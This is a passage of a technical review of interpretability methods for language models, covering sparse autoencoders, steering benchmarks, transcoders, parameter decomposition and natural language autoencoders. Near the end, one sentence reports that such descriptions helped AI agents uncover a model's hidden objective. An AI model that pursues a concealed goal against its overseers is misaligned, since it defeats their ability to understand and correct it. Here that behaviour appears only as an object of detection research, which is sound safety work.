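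Whether a latent's effects should be similar across prompts depends on what the latent does. Hoang and colleagues call a latent value-like if it is tied to fixed information, such as a fact about Paris, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. A copying latent might raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The cosine similarity between those two effects is zero, even though the latent performs the same operation in both prompts.

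The researchers used four tasks to find pointer-like latents. In one, a random sequence of words is repeated, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time. The others are matching words to arbitrary labels, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating single words, though translation also requires some stored knowledge. They selected latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently active across its prompt formats. For value-like latents, they used those the masks had selected for a city's country.

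The effects rarely had a consistent direction. Of the 239 pointer-like selections, counting a latent again for each task and SAE, only three had effects along a single direction, and three more had effects within a small number of dimensions. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and the other 159 didn't fit any of the study's categories. Of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data, 25 had effects along a single direction, and 14 to 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects within a few dimensions.

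This is a problem for steering, which normally adds the same vector in every context to produce the same effect. It is much weaker evidence that the latents are not features of the model. The latent contributes along a fixed decoder direction, but later layers can use that contribution differently in each prompt, and copying requires them to do so.

Further tests suggest that the pointer-like latents do matter. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them from the TopK SAE, accuracy at matching words to labels fell from 100% to 18%. Removing nine random latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Removing the pointer-like latents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every task and SAE, although on the copying task with the ReLU SAE the gap was only two percentage points (96% against 98%). These results come from one layer of one model.

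### Selective latents with little effect

A latent can respond to exactly the right inputs and still have little influence on the model's answer. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each of 16 names, at least one latent was strongly active when the name was the correct answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated name.

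Removing one of these latents reduced the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits, from about 3.8, and had almost no effect on sentences with other answers. With 15 of them removed at once, the model was still correct on 98.4% of sentences. The latents therefore contribute to the answer, but the model can usually get it right without them.

One possible reason for this is that the other latents also carry information about the name. About 87 latents were active on each input, and the 15 selective ones explained only 31% of the variance. Models can also compensate for damage. Makelov and colleagues mention components that become active only when another one fails, so ablating a component can have little effect even if it normally plays a large role.

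The most selective latents tended to have the smallest effects. The latent for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. For "Jane", the ratio was 19 and the drop was 1.16 logits. Across ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which could easily be chance with so few points but is still a good reason not to rank latents by selectivity alone.

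When Munigety reworded the sentences, the latents stayed active at nearly the same strength and still distinguished perfectly between sentences with their name as the answer and sentences without it. But the average effect of removing a latent fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A latent can therefore detect a feature reliably in a new setting but be a much less reliable way to control what the model does with that feature.

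### Detecting and steering

A probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a known concept from the whole activation. A sparse probe makes the same prediction from only one or a few SAE latents. It is therefore limited to directions that the SAE learned without labels for the concept, whereas an ordinary probe can use any direction. In the first-letter study, for example, the ordinary probe detected that "short" starts with S, but the best single latent for S did not.

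With enough labels, an ordinary probe should usually outperform a sparse one. A sparse probe could do better if labels are scarce, because it has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns, or if its latents are easier to check by hand. According to agarriga, many simple concepts have a latent that predicts them well.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using SAEs for practical tasks. According to agarriga, the team was disappointed and switched from SAEs to probes. agarriga considers this the turning point in the field's opinion of SAEs. But Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 at the end of that year, so it evidently still saw a use for SAEs as research tools.

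Steering led to a similar disappointment. Zhengxuan Wu and others introduced AxBench in 2025 to compare ways of making a model write about a given concept. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A method that produces incoherent text therefore can't make up for it by mentioning the concept constantly. SAEs did worse than several simple baselines, and asking the model to include the concept worked best.

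Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the labels partly caused this. AxBench used existing descriptions, which a language model had written from the text that activates each latent. It also used one steering strength for all latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity predicted the tags. They estimated how strongly each latent affects the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each.

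With latents selected this way, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. The remaining disadvantage must therefore come mainly from fluency or following instructions, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as controlled damage to the model.

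This fairly rebuts the claim that latents can't steer, but it addresses a narrower question than AxBench did. Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents that matched a topic best, whereas a user normally starts with a concept, and the SAE may have no latent for it. Their topics were also simpler, and prompting improved on them too. Shafran and colleagues' results show how much the selection of latents matters. When they picked latents at random, steering toward the centres of their regions worked about twice as well as SAEs in Gemma 2 2B.

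Jørgensen and Hansen also found that selecting latents without considering their effect on the output worked almost as well. This seems to conflict with Munigety's finding that selective latents can have small effects. But steering a broad topic with a strongly amplified latent is a different test from removing a latent at its normal strength, and a latent may do well on only one of them.

### What the scores imply, and the case for discovery

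A dictionary can match the model's computation and still score low on these tasks. Even a perfect list of the model's features would probably be worse than prompting at steering, because developers train models to follow instructions. It could also be worse than a probe at detecting a concept that people care about but the model represents only indirectly. A real feature can also steer poorly if its label is wrong, if the steering strength is badly chosen, or if it acts like a pointer to other information.

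A high score doesn't establish a match either, because DAS can succeed through a dormant pathway, and partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on several benchmarks. A failure is most informative when a dictionary that matched the computation should have succeeded. In MIB, for example, masks that could select any of the latents did worse than masks over arbitrary coordinates, which is evidence against the latents as units for the variables tested.

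The best argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody has thought to look for. With probes and DAS, a researcher has to name the concept first. If the model doesn't use that concept, as may be the case for carrying a one, the result gives little indication of what the model does instead. A search for a carry variable would not have revealed the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama when it does addition.

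The pointer-like latents illustrate how such a search can work. Hoang and colleagues didn't specify in advance what the latents should represent. They listed the latents active on nearly every example of a task, found that some recurred across different tasks, and confirmed by ablation that the listed latents mattered. Munigety tested names that were absent from the SAE's training data and unexpectedly found that one latent was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, and another for Lucy and Emma. Neither latent had stood out on the original names.

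A dictionary can be useful for generating hypotheses even if it is incomplete or performs no better than a probe, as long as researchers test those hypotheses by other means. It is much less useful for showing that a concept is absent. The SAE may have absorbed the concept into more specific latents or left it in the reconstruction error, or its training data may not have included the kind of text in which the concept occurs.

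## Decompositions that also use gradients, later layers or weights

Two networks can use the same activations differently, so researchers looking for features of the model have also used gradients, later layers and weights.

### Gradients and the directions that later layers read

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation gives the effect on the output of a small change in each entry. In the small network that squares its input, the output is h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ + 2h₄, so the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 2) for every input. A commenter on Apollo Research's post pointed out that PCA on the gradients therefore finds the direction the network reads, which PCA on the activations missed. (We have to skip the centring step, because subtracting the average from a constant gradient leaves zero.)

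This case is easy because the network has only one output, which is a linear function of the hidden layer. Suppose instead that later layers read along two directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), equally often and equally strongly. Apart from a constant factor, PCA then uses the same matrix as in the French and cooking example, so it returns the same two mixtures. PCA on the gradients identifies the plane that later layers read, but not the two directions within it. In Apollo Research's larger example, gradient PCA could return at most 10,000 directions for the layer's 80,000 results, because the output weights read only 10,000 dimensions.

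Gradients alone also ignore how much the activations vary. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, therefore combined the two kinds of PCA. Their method starts at the last layer, works backwards, and has two steps for each layer:

1. Run PCA on the activations, drop the components with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
2. For every input, compute the gradient of each component in the next layer with respect to each rescaled component in this one. Run PCA without centring on these gradients, drop the directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

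This prevents a direction from ranking high just because its variance is large. In the earlier example of y = 0.01u + w, where u and w have variances of 100 and 1, the first step rescales u to u′, which has a variance of 1, so y = 0.1u′ + w. The gradient is then (0.1, 1), so the method keeps a single direction that is almost entirely w, whereas ordinary PCA ranks u first.

The method worked fairly well on small networks. In image classifiers trained on animals and vehicles, it found one direction in each layer that separated the two groups, while PCA spread the distinction over several components. When the researchers set this direction's coefficient to the average for the correct group, one classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the classifier uses the direction. But on GPT-2 small, the new directions were no easier to interpret than principal components.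 The method can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it would fail if GPT-2 relies on superposition, though the experiment doesn't show that superposition was the cause.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, but its loss depends on the model's output:

L = KL(p̂, p) + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

Here p is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and p̂ is the distribution when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. The language model's weights stay fixed during training. Reconstructing a pattern that has no effect on the output no longer lowers the loss, so training does not push the SAE to use latents for it.

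*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared three SAEs that worsened GPT-2 small's predictions by similar amounts when inserted in the middle of the network.

| Training | Active latents per token | Live latents | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
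| End-to-end, plus matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE, so it must have many latents that represent things that matter little to the model's predictions. End-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

An end-to-end SAE can also produce the right output from a reconstruction that differs from the real activation. In the squaring network, a latent that reads along (1, 1, 2, 2) has the value x². If it writes along (1, 0, 0, 0), the output is still x², but for x = −2 the reconstruction is (4, 0, 0, 0), whereas the real activation is (0, 2, 0, 1). Writing x² along (0, 1, 0, 0) would give the same output, so the output doesn't determine the decoder direction.

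Braun and colleagues found signs of this problem in GPT-2. With the end-to-end SAE inserted, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, and SAEs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. They therefore added a third term to the loss, the squared error in the activations of the later layers:

L = KL(p̂, p) + λ(c₁ + … + cₘ) + β × (average of ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖² over later layers k)

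This version, in the last row of the table, kept most of the gain in sparsity. Its later activations were about as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE's, and its latents were similar across seeds. But the new term also rewards the SAE for reproducing patterns in later layers that may not affect the output.

Some of the benefit of end-to-end training may come from a small correction rather than from better latents. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20 to 50% of the increase in the model's loss caused by the SAEs, and at three of four sparsity levels on Gemma 2 2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training. A very small correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the gain, and combining several kinds of correction added little. Karvonen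 concludes that ordinary SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. Scores on other tests, such as detecting concepts or changing one fact without affecting others, rose in some cases and fell in others.

End-to-end training doesn't solve the problem of combined features either. In the example of the four coloured shapes, both dictionaries reproduce the output exactly, so the sparsity penalty still favours one latent per object.

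### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input:

cᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + sᵢ)

L = ‖MLP(x) − (b + c₁d₁ + … + cₘdₘ)‖² + λ(c₁ + … + cₘ)

The transcoder's latents replace the whole MLP layer, so researchers can trace how the layer turns inputs into outputs without decomposing its hidden neurons. Input patterns that the MLP ignores don't help the transcoder predict the MLP's output. But the transcoder still has to reproduce everything in that output, including anything that no later layer uses.

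A transcoder may also compute the output differently from the MLP it replaces. In the squaring network, the input is a single number x, and each latent can only rise or only fall as x increases, so no single latent can equal x². The transcoder would need several latents, most naturally separate ones for positive and negative inputs, which is the same division by sign that misled PCA.

A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. Each latent has one activation value, computed from all of those layers, and a separate decoder direction dᵢₗ for each layer l:

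L = Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ (Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖)

This helps with features that persist in the residual stream, for which ordinary SAEs would have a separate latent at every layer. A crosscoder can combine those latents. However, a pattern that no layer uses also stays in the stream unless a layer erases it, so training favors representing that pattern too. Another commenter on Apollo Research's post noted that crosscoders have no well-defined way to intervene on a latent while the model is running, which makes it harder to check whether the model uses that latent.

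In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research named end-to-end SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as ways to bring in more information. But they doubted that the basic version of any public technique could handle all the relevant counterexamples, or even just the ones listed in their post. They were beginning to work on decomposing the weights at the time.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, so that only a few parts are needed for any one input. The most developed version is VPD, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as

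W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads its input along a direction v and writes along a direction u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, VPD multiplies each part by a number between its estimated importance and 1. The model's output should then stay almost the same. A part with an importance of 0 can therefore be present, absent or anything in between, in any combination with other such parts. VPD's loss has five terms:

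- the change in the output when the multipliers are random
- the change in the output when an optimiser chooses the multipliers to do the most damage
- the total importance of all parts
- an extra penalty on parts that are important for many tokens
- the size of Δ

The requirement about combinations rules out combined features in the example of the coloured shapes. Each object's activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, so

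blue square = red square + blue circle − red circle

A part for blue squares must be removable on the other three objects. If it is removable because it reads zero on all three, it must also read zero on blue squares, since it reads linearly. An SAE avoids this constraint because its encoder has a bias and a ReLU.

The same requirement should prevent splitting, since extra parts would interfere if left in on inputs that don't need them. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. When they increased the dictionary size of transcoders from 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion.

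They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million outside the token embeddings. About 10,000 parts were in use, with an average of 205 per token. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The corresponding figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE was 10%, although that SAE replaced the activations of only one layer. The comparison is rough because the models are so different.

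VPD also decomposed attention layers, which are hard to decompose with SAEs and transcoders. One pair of parts directed attention to recent tokens in several attention heads. Removing the interaction between the two parts greatly reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong.

### What parameter decomposition leaves open

VPD only partly met its own requirement. When the optimiser had 20 steps to find a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. With 320 steps it was 40, which means the output had changed completely. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because an optimiser can exploit tiny amounts of interference that would never matter in practice. But they don't know how much robustness is enough.

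VPD also depends on variation in the data. The weights contain everything the network can compute, but VPD uses its training inputs to learn how to divide them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the developers wrote that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. Circuits that are always active together pose the same problem.

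Finally, VPD's results depend on how it defines a simple part. The squaring network's output weights, (1, 1, 2, 2), could form one part or be split into (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 2). Either way, each input needs at most one part. But the single part is important on four of the five inputs and each split part on only two, so the penalty on frequent use favours splitting. VPD would then describe two mechanisms, one for positive and one for negative inputs, instead of a single one that reads x², though both descriptions are accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how simple a part is.

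Larger models have so far required a different objective. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, introduced ASPD, which uses a sparse code to decide which parts of a matrix are active at each token. The code has to reconstruct activations in the residual stream, and the active parts have to reproduce the matrix's output. They tested ASPD, VPD and a transcoder on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

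| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

As of late 2026, Qwen3-8B appears to be the largest model on which anyone has used parameter decomposition, and only on this one attention matrix. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, into 442,368 parts. In one attention head that helps GPT-2 complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, removing two parts strongly suppressed the attention pattern the head uses for this task.

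ASPD is easier to train partly because it doesn't require unimportant parts to be removable in any combination. When Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's requirements, the results were mixed or worse. But without the removability requirement, nothing prevents ASPD from learning a part for blue squares. The sparse code that activates the parts is also trained to reconstruct activations, and this training can favour combined features for the same reasons as in an SAE. The largest parameter decompositions therefore have some of the problems that decomposing the weights was meant to avoid.

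### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced an autoencoder that replaces the list of latents with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. If z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, the loss is

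L = ‖x − R(z)‖²

Researchers can't check directly whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows in advance what an activation represents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore scores a description by how well the second model can rebuild the activation from it. The descriptions preserved 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions contain real information about the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, a description mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme it went on to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time. The descriptions also helped AI agents discover that a model had a hidden objective, even when the agents had no access to its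 training data.

But descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions, and these errors didn't become rarer with training. The describing model might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Its initial training may also bias it, since it learned from another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text.

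Even a completely accurate description might concern features of the activations rather than of the model, because the loss again depends on reconstructing a single layer. In the squaring network, knowing that x is −2 is enough to rebuild the hidden activation exactly, while knowing that x² is 4 leaves two possibilities. The loss therefore favours a description that includes the sign, which the network discards.
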